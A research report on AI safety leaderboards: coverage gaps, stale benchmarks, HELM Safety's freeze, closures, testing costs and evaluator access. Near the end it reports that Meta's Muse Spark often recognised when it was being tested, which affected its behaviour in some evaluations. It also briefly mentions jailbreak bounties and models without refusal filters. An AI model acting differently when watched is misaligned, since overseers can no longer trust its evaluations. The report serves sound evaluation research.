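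Google DeepMind benefited from a similar gap on HELM Safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on BBQ, the multiple-choice test of social stereotypes, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 0.96. Random guessing would get some answers right, so the test harness probably failed to parse the model's answers. The published average of 0.87 matches the mean of the other four tests. Counting the zero would have lowered it to 0.70 and moved Google DeepMind from a tie for fourth to seventh. Leaving out a failed run is reasonable, but it puts an average of four tests in a column where every other average covers five.

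Across the nine companies and four sources there are 36 possible scores. Four are missing and two are incomplete, so 30 (83%) are complete.

### Stale code and datasets

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. It lists 137 stale GitHub repositories (70% of 195) and 96 stale Hugging Face datasets (49%). At least 38 benchmarks must have both a stale repository and a stale dataset, because the two counts add up to 233, which is 38 more than the number of benchmarks.

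These figures are hard to interpret because Solanke doesn't define "stale". A large share would be unsurprising if the term means no changes for six months, but 70% would be far more worrying if it means three years. New benchmarks peaked at 57 in 2023, so a short threshold would include many projects that their authors had simply finished.

The denominator is also a problem, because the 195 benchmarks include any without a public repository, and those can't have a stale repository. If, hypothetically, 40 had none, the stale share of the rest would be 137 of 155, or 88%.

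A test can still be usable when its repository is no longer updated. BBQ dates from 2021, and HELM Safety was still using it in 2026. Its questions are a fixed list and need little upkeep. Other operators can also copy a test into their own software, and then the original repository matters very little. AIMS's *HarmBench* page describes how Stanford's HELM team sent HarmBench's 400 harmful requests to models directly and judged the replies with its own method. The original benchmark disguises the requests with 16 attack methods. HarmBench therefore exists in two versions, and maintaining one has little effect on the other.

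HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* warns that its tests may stop working as outside services change and developers withdraw old models. The risk is greater for tests that use another company's model as judge, or give an agent a simulated computer, than for multiple-choice questions with an answer key. Solanke's totals don't separate these types of test.

Recent activity on a repository also doesn't prove that a benchmark is still informative. AIMS marks HarmBench as saturated, based on HELM Safety's results for 81 models, and maintaining the code would not change that. But saturation depends on which models a reader wants to compare. In the Summer 2026 Index, HarmBench scores ranged from 0.47 for Mistral to 0.99 for OpenAI and Alibaba. The test could no longer separate the leaders, but it still showed that the weakest model was far behind them.

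A better sign of abandonment is whether the operator still publishes results for new models. ChinAI, a newsletter about AI in China, checked three Chinese safety benchmarks this way and concluded that follow-through was lacking. One was SuperCLUE-Safety, which launched in September 2023. Its operator kept posting updates about its other benchmarks at least weekly, but posted nothing further about the safety one. The operator was still in business, so it had either lost interest in the safety benchmark or put its effort elsewhere.

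Three benchmarks are too few to estimate how common this is. The test may also have had some use after the operator went quiet, since ChinAI found an article about how a model from the phone maker OPPO performed on it in September 2024. Still, checking for new results takes only a little longer than checking the date of the last code change, and is much closer to what a leaderboard's readers need to know.

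### Six flagships on five leaderboards

The counts above use different models and dates, so their percentages aren't comparable. The table below covers five leaderboards and uses the same reference set for each, the flagship models of six developers in early December 2026.

The table uses Claude Fable 5.2 for Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI, Gemini 4 Neon for Google DeepMind and Kimi K3.1 Pro for Moonshot. Meta's flagship is Muse Wonder, which *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced on 12 October. The choice is less certain for xAI, which renamed itself SpaceXAI in July. It released Grok 4.6 as its flagship on 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). F5 has since tested Grok 4.7, so the table uses that. This slightly favours F5, because its own ranking is the evidence for the newer model.

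The results come from Scale AI's Fortress page, F5's public top ten, FAR.AI's launch post *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, and the Future of Life Institute's copies of HELM Safety and the Center for AI Safety's dashboard. The HELM Safety entries for Meta and Moonshot come from Stanford HAI's chart. "Earlier" means the leaderboard lists only an older model from the same developer. The dates are those of the results, all in 2026.

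| Flagship | Fortress (early December) | F5 top ten (23 November) | FAR.AI (29 July) | HELM Safety (31 May) | Center for AI Safety (15 May) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Tested | Earlier: Fable 5.1 | Earlier: Fable 5 | Earlier: Opus 4.7 | Earlier: Opus 4.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Tested | Earlier: GPT-6 Luna | Earlier: GPT-5.6 Sol | Earlier: GPT-5.5 | Earlier: GPT-5.5 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Tested | Absent | Earlier: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Earlier: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Earlier: Gemini 3.1 Pro |
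| Muse Wonder | Earlier: Muse Spark | Absent | Absent | Earlier: Llama 4 Maverick | Earlier or absent |
| Grok 4.7 | No new entry | Tested | Earlier: Grok 4.5 | Earlier: Grok 4.3 | Earlier: Grok 4.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Tested | Absent | Absent | Earlier: Kimi K2 | Earlier or absent |
| **Coverage** | **4 of 6 (67%)** | **1 of 6 (17%)** | **0 of 6** | **0 of 6** | **0 of 6** |

With only six models, each one changes a leaderboard's coverage by 17 percentage points, so small differences mean little. Fortress's 67% is a minimum. The table counts the Meta and xAI flagships as untested because neither company has a model among the nine entries that Scale AI marks as new.

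F5's 17% is based only on the ten models displayed on its page. F5 tests many more, and some of the missing flagships may have scored too low to appear. A buyer checking whether a particular model is risky can't distinguish a poor result from no result, which is a problem with any top ten for safety.

The three zeros have different causes. FAR.AI's and the Center for AI Safety's results predate all six flagships, and either may have added newer models since. At launch, FAR.AI had results for the then-current flagships of four of the six developers. One of those results stayed current for only two weeks, until Grok 4.6 replaced Grok 4.5.

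HELM Safety's count of zero will not change, because HELM stopped adding evaluations to its leaderboards on 1 June 2026. The Future of Life Institute had retrieved HELM Safety's results the day before, when the leaderboard had scores for eight of the institute's nine chosen models. Six months later it had none for the six flagship models in the table, although all six developers still appear on it.

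Only five of the table's 30 cells contain a current result. Fortress and F5 together cover five of the six flagships, but no flagship has a current result on both, so neither leaderboard can be used to check the other. Their scores also aren't comparable, because Fortress measures how much harmful detail a model provides and F5 measures resistance to a different set of attacks.

Muse Wonder has no current result on any of the five, though Meta has offered it to outside programmers since its launch. By early December, it had been available for about eight weeks. Muse Spark was missing from all four of the Future of Life Institute's sources in May but was later added to Fortress, so Muse Wonder may be added too.

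HELM Safety and AIR-Bench supplied two of the institute's four benchmark indicators, and neither will have results for models released since June. For its next edition, the institute will have to find other sources, run the tests itself, or go back to using stand-ins.

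## Case histories of leaderboards that stopped or slowed

Stanford permanently froze HELM Safety just under nineteen months after publishing its first ranking. It is the best-documented case of a safety leaderboard that stopped, because Stanford published the launch plans, the results and the policy that ended it. Several other AI leaderboards closed in 2025. Most of them ranked models on capability rather than safety, but running them involved much the same work.

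### HELM Safety from launch to freeze

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) began HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) in 2022 because developers had tested their models on so few of the same benchmarks that nobody could compare them. According to *HELM Benchmark*, an independent wiki article on systems-analysis.ru, the average model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's 16 core tests before the project. The researchers tested 30 models and raised the figure to 96.0%. They planned to keep updating HELM as a "living" benchmark.

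Kaiyom and colleagues took the same approach to safety in November 2024 and described their ranking of 24 models as part of an "ongoing effort". These are the versions with known dates:

| HELM Safety version | Date | Average days per version since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8 November 2024 | – |
| 1.1.0 | 6 February 2025 | 90 |
| 1.7.0 | 19 May 2025 | 17 |
| 1.16.0 | 2 October 2025 | 15 |
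| 1.17.0 | 24 November 2025 | 53 |

The dates for versions 1.1.0 and 1.7.0 come from folders on Stanford NLP's server, so Stanford may have published those results slightly earlier or later. If it skipped no version numbers, it released a new version about every 16 days between February and October 2025, which is faster than F5's monthly schedule.

When the updates ended is less clear. In July 2026, systems-analysis.ru still listed version 1.17.0 as the latest. That version probably included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, since both appear in Stanford HAI's chart of HELM Safety scores. But the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index includes HELM Safety scores for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, which all came out after those two models. The institute retrieved the scores on 31 May 2026.

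Stanford may have added results that the wiki missed, in which case it was still testing major new models until shortly before the freeze. Otherwise, someone ran the tests on these models separately, and the public board had already gone 189 days without a new version by the freeze. The last result therefore dates from sometime between 24 November 2025 and 31 May 2026.

The tests had changed much less than the list of models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives results for version 1.16.0 from the same five tests as at launch. On four of them, all six models with results scored between 0.92 and 1.00. Only HarmBench separated the models clearly, with scores from 0.40 to 0.98, so it largely determined their order.

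Stanford AIMS Lab counts four of the five tests as saturated: HarmBench, XSTest and, in its entries for version 1.17.0, *SimpleSafetyTests* and *Anthropic Red Team*. Even without the freeze, Stanford would soon have had to replace most of the tests.

Stanford replaced earlier HELM boards when it stopped updating them, but HELM Safety has no successor. Stanford released the last version of the original board, now called HELM Classic, in November 2023 and launched HELM Lite a month later. It released the last version of HELM Lite in January 2025 and launched HELM Capabilities that March.

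### What maintenance mode stops and allows

HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Stanford no longer adds features to the software or evaluations to the leaderboards, but both stay online, and volunteers maintain the code when they have time. The software had been active until then, with Stanford CRFM releasing *crfm-helm 0.5.16* (2026) on 30 April.

Outsiders can still contribute to the software. HELM's policy welcomes:

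- support for notable models and the companies that provide them
- notable new tests
- updates when an outside service changes how it works
- fixes for significant bugs

A model or test is notable if it is widely used, has appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, or matters a great deal to a particular community. The maintainers reject minor variants of existing models and home-made tests. Contributors must describe their proposal and wait for a reply before submitting code.

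GPT-6.2 Astra would easily count as notable. A volunteer could add it to the software, run the five safety tests and publish the scores, but Stanford would not put them on its leaderboard, and readers would have to decide whether to trust the volunteer. Anyone may also run a public copy of HELM, provided they credit the original and don't claim Stanford's endorsement. A successor would therefore lack Stanford's name, which was probably a large part of why people trusted the ranking.

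The maintainers expect the core software to work for a long time, but advise users to check individual tests and connections to models first, since these may break. HELM Safety's two judge models are a likely weak point, because if either is withdrawn, anyone repeating the tests will need a different judge.

Scores on a frozen HELM board can still change. *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry), a leaderboard for Arabic-language tasks, added a correction on 3 June 2026, two days after the freeze. A bug had removed the passages that some questions were about, and fixing it slightly changed some scores. Volunteers might similarly correct Gemini 3.1 Pro's zero on BBQ, but the policy doesn't require them to.

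A reader could also miss the freeze. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the introduction to the software, has a notice at the top, but further down CRFM still describes its leaderboards as containing results for "recent models". According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm*, the developers had earlier added a badge that marks each release of a leaderboard as latest or stale. If the badge only compares releases with one another, it will mark the final release as the latest indefinitely.

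Stanford gives no reason in its policy for freezing the leaderboards. It cites "lack of bandwidth", meaning people's time, but only to explain why the maintainers no longer support research collaborations. The lack of time could have come from a funding cut, a departure, a new research interest or a decision that the boards were no longer worth the work, and it may not be why Stanford froze the leaderboards.

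The project depended heavily on one person. Yifan Mai, who helped write the HELM Safety launch article, published all six software releases from 0.5.2 to 0.5.7, although more than thirty people contributed to one of them. A change in Mai's workload could have slowed the whole project, but this dependence is not evidence that such a change happened.

### AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch ranked companies on safety with far fewer resources than HELM. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) presented it on 30 April 2024 as a list of actions that leading AI developers should take, with an assessment of how well some of those developers were doing. He ran the project alone and described it as "unincorporated, unfunded".

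In the comments on *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, a reader suggested a second, simpler version for the general public. Stein-Perlman replied that it would be "effortful and costly" and that he expected someone else to fill the niche soon. The Future of Life Institute's letter grades now come close to filling it.

The project was still growing a year after launch. On 26 May 2025, Stein-Perlman used *AI Lab Watch* to announce a new safety scorecard and a website about how companies assess risk. He last updated AI Lab Watch in September 2025. His forum profile now lists it as previous work and says he is researching donation opportunities.

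The profile gives no reason why he stopped. He may simply have moved on, which ends an unfunded one-person project unless someone takes it over. A new scorecard came out four months before the end, which shows that recent activity is a poor sign that a board will last.

### Closures of capability boards

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, launched its Open LLM Leaderboard in the summer of 2023, according to Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*. The leaderboard ranked openly available models on capability rather than safety. By June 2024, models were approaching human-level scores, and Hugging Face replaced the tests with harder ones, as *The Batch* described in *Challenging Human-Level Models*. HELM Safety never had a similar update.

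It was also much bigger. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* puts the total at more than 11,000 models, about 17 a day over the board's life. In 2024, the Hugging Face team wrote that it was "stretched quite thin" and wanted to hire an intern. It had put off discussions about contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data, to work on new evaluation software.

In February 2025, Hugging Face rescored 3,751 leaderboard submissions because its software had rejected correct math answers over their formatting. TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that the average score on the affected test rose by 4.66 percentage points and that some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in March. The rescoring may have added to the team's workload, but the timing alone does not show that it led to the closure.

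The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute, archived its leaderboards two months later. These were not safety leaderboards either. In a notice on its *Leaderboards* page, Ai2 said it planned to keep past results online but accept no new submissions from mid-May 2025. Ai2 gave no reason in the notice.

Meta closed Papers with Code, a site that collected benchmark results from research papers on all subjects, in July 2025. The site hosted more than half of the 1,045 leaderboards that Zhao and colleagues had studied, so Meta's decision took hundreds of them offline at once. HELM's old scores, by contrast, are still available online.

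DecodingTrust, a set of tests covering risks such as toxicity, bias and privacy leaks, formed the basis of a safety leaderboard that opened on Hugging Face in early 2024. Users could submit open models, while Hugging Face generally chose the closed ones. This leaderboard is harder to classify because it is unclear when it received its last result, or why. Researchers could keep using the tests even if nobody maintained the leaderboard, because Stanford added them to HELM's software. Ecosyste.ms records later improvements to Stanford's version.

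### Who pays, and what they pay for

Companies supported some of Stanford's leaderboards. HELM Long Context, which tests how well models use very long documents, was a collaboration with the luxury-goods group LVMH. Mai and Attia (2025) disclose in *HELM Long Context* that the money came from the Industrial Affiliate Program of HAI, the university's AI institute. HELM Arabic was a collaboration with Arabic.AI, which makes Arabic language models. HELM's software also includes a group of nine tests labelled as IBM enterprise tests, on subjects such as legal contracts and financial news, but the label does not show whether IBM paid for them.

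These partners seem to have influenced which subjects Stanford covered. Companies can easily see the commercial value of leaderboards on long documents, business tasks and Arabic. It is harder to persuade them to fund a ranking of how reliably models refuse to harass people. HELM Arabic does include one safety test, AraTrust, so a partner interested mainly in capability may still fund a little safety testing.

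The last two leaderboards on CRFM's blog in 2025 were HELM Long Context, on 29 September, and HELM Arabic, in December (Stanford CRFM, 2025). Both had corporate partners, and HELM Safety kept its old tests during the same period. Stanford evidently managed both sponsored and safety work for a while, since it released HELM Safety 1.16.0 three days after launching HELM Long Context, and version 1.17.0 less than a month before HELM Arabic. It is unclear from the record whether Stanford could have built a harder safety leaderboard without the sponsored projects, or whether the partners' support helped keep the whole team going.

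Unlike LVMH, Arabic.AI had a model on the board it helped produce. Its LLM-X came first on HELM Arabic and had the highest score on six of the seven tests, including AraTrust. Mai and colleagues turned off extended reasoning where it was optional and left out models where it could not be turned off. This made the comparison among the remaining models fairer, but it may have excluded some of the strongest competitors. CRFM also lists no model families from Anthropic or xAI, so a buyer could not tell from this board whether LLM-X was better than Claude or Grok at Arabic.

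The result may still be right. A company that specialises in Arabic could well make the best Arabic model, and Stanford published every request and response so that outsiders can check the scores. But outsiders cannot tell from those records how a missing model would have done, so when a ranking includes a sponsor's own model, the choice of competitors deserves as much attention as the scoring.

### Conflicts of interest on vendors' boards

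Reiter (2025) argues that a high leaderboard position brings model developers money, especially from investors. He was writing about capability leaderboards, but the point also applies to safety leaderboards if customers use them to choose a model. An operator that depends on developers for sponsorship then has a reason to avoid upsetting them, for instance by testing an embarrassing model late or omitting it. Scale AI has this kind of conflict because it sells evaluation software to AI developers and also ranks their models.

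Security vendors have nearly the opposite incentive. A company that sells protection for AI systems benefits when customers believe that models are unsafe without it, so it has reason to choose attacks that work. It may also want to test new models early, while they are in the news. These incentives could improve coverage but also bias the scores.

Some vendors publish rankings as buying guides. Superagent promises that its *Safety Benchmark for AI* will help companies choose the safest models for their products. In November 2025, GPT-5 led the table with 83 points out of 100, and the model in tenth place had 77. Superagent chooses the tests and their weights, and a modest change in either could reorder the top ten because the gaps are so small. Readers need the test questions and methods to judge whether those choices were fair, but a vendor may keep some of these private.

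Commercial ownership does not guarantee frequent updates. Scale AI's Fortress had the best coverage in the comparison of six flagship models, and F5 publishes every month, which is consistent with businesses maintaining their boards better. But HELM Safety was updated more often than F5 for much of 2025, and the commercially owned Open LLM Leaderboard and Papers with Code both closed. Companies have reason to maintain a ranking while it attracts customers and to drop it when their priorities change.

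Comparing update schedules also leaves out how much work each update takes, which is far more for FAR.AI than for F5. A fair comparison of owners would need leaderboards with similar tests, and there are too few public safety leaderboards for that.

### Arguments for closing a leaderboard

Closing a board is sometimes reasonable. Once its tests are saturated, the maintainers may do more good by building a new board than by adding models to the old one. HELM Capabilities, for example, replaced HELM Lite with harder questions that could again distinguish the leading models. Also, a university group exists to do research, and running the same five tests every two weeks is mostly routine work.

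In a post on Hugging Face's site on 14 March 2025, burtenshaw called the Open LLM Leaderboard "completed, retired" and pointed readers to boards run by other groups, including Arena. burtenshaw argued that sharing the work among many groups would last longer than relying on one company to evaluate every model. This argument has some merit, because several independent boards are less likely to disappear together, and each can specialise.

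One user who replied strongly disagreed, complaining that the old board had been open to everyone's models while the replacements mostly contained models from established providers, so amateur developers had nowhere left to compare their work. The new boards did not cover the same models, and burtenshaw's links led to boards for chat, vision, reward models and agents, but none devoted to safety.

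Stanford's maintenance policy leaves a similar gap. It recommends other open-source evaluation software to people who need active support. This helps researchers who can run their own tests, but someone who only wants to look up which current model is safest needs another leaderboard. The argument that a board has outlived its use is much stronger when the operator names a replacement that does the same job, as Stanford did for HELM Lite but not for HELM Safety.

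### Evidence about causes

Limited staff time is the closest thing to a common factor in these cases. AI Lab Watch had one person, Hugging Face's team described itself as overstretched, and HELM's maintainers no longer had time for collaborations. But none of the three gave this as the reason for ending its leaderboard, and many overstretched teams keep going. Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard for months after its team said it was overstretched, and did a major rescoring.

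The type of funding is also a poor guide to which boards stopped. AI Lab Watch had no money, HELM had some corporate support and Hugging Face's board had a company behind it, yet all three stopped. A grant might still have kept AI Lab Watch going, for instance by paying for a successor, and a large enough one might have paid for a new HELM Safety. The cases show only that a sponsor or commercial owner is not enough to keep a board running.

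These case histories also have a selection problem because they include no matched group of surviving boards. Features common among closed boards may be just as common among survivors. Suppose, hypothetically, that eight out of ten closed boards had a single lead maintainer. That would not be evidence that having one contributes to closure if eight out of ten surviving boards had one too. Half of the cases are also capability boards, which attract different users and sponsors than safety boards do.

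Operators could provide better evidence with little effort. A closing notice could give the date of the last test, the hours and money that each update took, and whether the operator had looked for a successor. Surviving boards would need to publish the same figures for comparison. Without these figures, readers can learn from HELM's policy when Stanford stopped and what it will still accept, but not whether more money, more staff or better tests would have kept HELM Safety running.

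## Evaluators' accounts of cost and access

A leaderboard operator with enough money and staff can still miss a new model if it can't get access to test it. Evaluators and developers have both described obstacles to access, but mostly for tests done before a model's release. Leaderboard operators usually test after release, so some of these accounts apply to them only in part.

### Models without a public interface

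A test harness needs a programming interface to send thousands of questions automatically. Without one, an evaluator would have to paste them into a chat app by hand. AIR-Bench has 5,694 test prompts, according to the Future of Life Institute, so this would take about 95 hours at one prompt per minute. The app may also add its own instructions and filters, in which case the score would measure the app rather than the model.

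When Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, the public could use it only through Meta's own website and app. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the programming interface was private. Meta opened the interface to developers in the United States on 8 July (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026, *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API*). By then the Future of Life Institute had stopped collecting its Summer 2026 evidence, which included no score for Muse Spark from any of its four benchmark sources.

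DeepSeek released V4, which anyone could download, a few days or weeks after Muse Spark. All four sources had a score for V4 by the end of May, so slow testing doesn't explain the gap. The four sources come from three separate groups (Stanford runs two of them), and it would be quite a coincidence if all three had skipped Muse Spark for unrelated reasons. Stanford froze HELM Safety 37 days before Meta opened the interface, which ruled out adding Muse Spark later.

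But some evaluators tested Muse Spark despite its private interface. It scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's capability index at launch. WaveSpeed, an AI vendor, wrote on its blog that Meta had given Artificial Analysis early access. Before release, Meta also had Scale AI test how well the model resisted harmful requests. The four scores are therefore most likely missing because the model had no public interface and Meta chose who got private access. This is an inference, since the institute's tables give no reason beyond "Not available" and it is unclear whether any of the operators asked Meta for access.

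A problem with early access is that the developer decides what the tester gets. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta once published benchmark results that made a model look more capable than the version most people could use. Testers with early access therefore need to repeat at least some tests on the public version.

A public interface doesn't guarantee a result either. Muse Wonder has one, but was still missing from all five leaderboards compared earlier.

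### Models released to selected users

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. According to the technology blog llmx-tech, about 40 organisations got access for defensive security work, and more than 99% of the software vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched. The Future of Life Institute says Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, in almost every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them.

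The restriction created a gap that doesn't appear in the coverage figures. The institute used Claude Opus 4.7 as Anthropic's flagship, and Opus 4.7 had a score on all four benchmark sources, so Anthropic's coverage looked complete. Yet dozens of organisations already had access to Mythos, a more capable Claude model. Leaving Mythos out makes sense if the reference set is publicly available models. But a reader mainly worried about the most dangerous models would have been looking at results for a less capable one without knowing it.

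Google DeepMind also initially limited Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users, but Artificial Analysis ranked the model first on its capability index on 28 October 2026. Like Muse Spark, it had an independent capability score before the public could test it. Developers have a commercial reason to help with a capability ranking at launch and less reason to help with a safety ranking, where they may do badly. However, two models are too few to show that this usually happens.

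Governments can also restrict access. The US Commerce Department suspended Claude Fable 5 in June, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model, according to the institute. An operator can do little about this except test quickly while a model is available.

### Rate limits and short testing windows

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share one interface with other testers, and they reached its usage cap before they could run large or thorough tests.

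Developers' own accounts support evaluators' reports of caps. The Future of Life Institute recorded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gave outside testers "elevated but capped" quotas, with limits higher than ordinary customers'. This is good evidence, because a developer that wants to look cooperative has no reason to invent a limit.

The evidence on how long testers get access is weaker. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each told the institute that the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester was between two and three weeks. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked the same question a year earlier, one developer answered more than three weeks and another more than two weeks. But the question was about the longest period, so a developer that gave one tester three weeks and another three days could truthfully answer "three weeks." The answers therefore neither confirm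 nor contradict what testers told Axios.

A shared usage cap can keep a tester from finishing a test before access ends. Developers measure use in tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write. Suppose a tester sends each of AIR-Bench's 5,694 prompts three times, and each prompt and its answer together take 1,700 tokens. The whole test would take about 29 million tokens, or six days under a hypothetical cap of 5 million tokens a day. If four testers shared that cap equally, the test would take 23 days, longer than the longest access OpenAI or Google DeepMind reported.

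A leaderboard operator that tests after release has no such deadline, so a cap only delays its results. But by the time they appear, the developer may have replaced the model.

### Terms of use and account bans

OpenAI lets outside evaluators publish without its approval if they test a model after release. Results from pre-release tests fall under a confidentiality agreement or need OpenAI's approval. An evaluator with early results may therefore have to rerun the tests on the public model before adding the results to a leaderboard.

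Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, also produce safety results that leaderboards can't use. Anthropic has offered up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first one that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of its test questions on biological risks. Both companies required participants to keep their findings confidential.

Account bans could prevent evaluators from testing models, but there is little evidence that they have. Developers ban accounts they suspect are being used for attacks, as Anthropic did after it discovered an espionage campaign in September 2025, and a safety test sends hundreds of requests that look much like an attacker's. Testers can't rely on bug bounties for protection. xAI's programme excludes model behaviour and AI safety, and Meta's protects researchers only if they act in good faith and follow all its rules. But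 none of the operators discussed so far has blamed a ban for a missing model. The clearest case of terms causing a gap is still the three grades that MLCommons left out of AILuminate's French results.

### Safeguards that block test questions

An ordinary customer account gives access to a model behind its developer's filters. If a filter blocks a virology question, the operator learns that the product is safe in this respect, but not what the model knows. That is enough for ranking products, but in a test of dangerous knowledge, the model may know far more than its score suggests, and an attacker who gets past the filter would have access to all of it.

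Developers solve this problem for the testers they choose. OpenAI and Meta have provided "helpful-only" versions of their models, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests. Google DeepMind switches off the filters relevant to each tester's subject. OpenAI also gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards and details of how its monitoring worked.

Some developers also promise not to keep the test questions. Google DeepMind said it neither logs nor retains testers' inputs unless they agree to share them, and OpenAI offers the same on request when technically feasible. This would help operators like Scale AI that want to keep their prompts out of training data. But these arrangements are for testing before release, and an operator with an ordinary account may not get them.

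### The price of adding a model

For a test made up of questions and answers, the price of running a model is easy to estimate:

cost = questions × repeats × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Muse Spark 1.1, for example, cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens in July 2026, according to de Paola and colleagues, and Meta bills the model's reasoning as output. Suppose an operator runs AIR-Bench's 5,694 prompts three times, for 17,082 answers. Each prompt takes 200 tokens and each answer 1,500, including reasoning. A judge model with the same prices then reads 1,000 tokens and writes 200 to mark each answer. All of these figures except the number of prompts and the prices are assumptions.

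| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 17,082 × 200 × $1.25 per million | $4.27 |
| Answers | 17,082 × 1,500 × $4.25 per million | $108.90 |
| Judge's reading | 17,082 × 1,000 × $1.25 per million | $21.35 |
| Judge's marking | 17,082 × 200 × $4.25 per million | $14.52 |
| **Total** | | **$149.04** |

Answer length affects the cost most. If the model reasons for longer and uses 10,000 tokens per answer, the total rises to about $770. If it also costs ten times as much per token, the total is about $7,300. A volunteer might not be able to afford that for every new model, but a company or a well-funded research group could.

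Tests of agents are far more expensive, because an agent takes many steps to complete a task and rereads much of its earlier work at each step. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs for their *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which ranks agents on capability tests such as coding and web navigation. The runs covered nine models and nine benchmarks, at an average of $1.84 per run, or about $4,400 per model. In the AIR-Bench example, an answer and its marking cost less than one cent. At $1.84 each, 17,082 runs would cost about $31,000.

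Harder tasks can cost even more. The Future of Life Institute put the cheapest of Mythos's searches for vulnerabilities at just under $50 per run. A thousand runs at that price would cost an operator about $50,000 per model. Cost may partly explain why Gray Swan's reward-hacking test covers only about a quarter of its models.

Sometimes the test material is the main expense. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, using serious vulnerabilities that nobody had published. Canal said each one could cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments were bidding for them too. These are one supplier's estimates for an unusually demanding test, and they do not apply to tests that use published questions.

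### Staff time

The cost of staff time is harder to estimate because operators don't publish how many hours they spend. Connecting a new model to the test harness may take very little time. For example, Meta's API accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's, so an operator with a working OpenAI connection only needs to change the address, the API key and the model's name.

Checking the results takes longer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored zero on BBQ when the test harness couldn't read its answers. Two days of an engineer's time on such problems, at a hypothetical $100 an hour, would cost $1,600, almost eleven times the $149 for running the model. For simple tests, then, staff time is probably a bigger obstacle than the price of tokens, which fits the complaints of Hugging Face's team and HELM's maintainers.

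Sayed and Schuldt (2025), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, put more emphasis on computing costs. They argue that these costs explain why large organisations support most leaderboards, and add that operators have to keep updating their tests, methods and infrastructure. They give no figures. Their argument about computing costs seems right for agent tests and for boards with thousands of models, but less so for an operator adding a few flagship models to a question-and-answer test.

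### Why developers restrict access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons why the company doesn't publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information could help people misuse its models, and some, such as details about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix the problems that assessors find before they publish.

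These are good reasons to delay publishing the details of a jailbreak that still works, but much weaker reasons to withhold a score. An attacker who learns that a model complied with 12% of harmful requests knows which model to try, but not how to break it. A developer may also want to withhold a score because it is bad, and an outsider can't easily tell that motive from a security concern.

Models with restricted access can still be tested by outside assessors, which OpenAI describes as an independent check on its own evaluations. The Future of Life Institute lists several assessors for GPT-5.5, including Apollo Research, SecureBio and US and UK government institutes. Google DeepMind used three for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta arranged for eight organisations to test or advise on Muse Spark, which was missing from all four public sources. Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM 5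 before release, and the Future of Life Institute found no public mention of any for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

The results of this testing are hard to compare because each evaluator examines different risks and the developer often writes the published summary. OpenAI and Google DeepMind make the final decision about what appears in their own model reports. Both offer to pay testers and say that payment doesn't depend on the findings.

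Private testing can also find problems that a leaderboard would miss. Meta disclosed that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo Research had yet seen, meaning that the model often recognised when it was being tested. In a follow-up, Meta found signs that this had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities, and they were mainly external tests with publicly available materials. Many leaderboards use published questions, so a good score for Muse Spark would need careful interpretation.

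Evaluators want to test models earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version, shortly before release, is too late, because a model can cause harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally. This may well be right, but if the best evaluators spend more time on unreleased models, they will have less time for comparisons the public can use.

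### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside a developer's offices. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members had company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto its reports.

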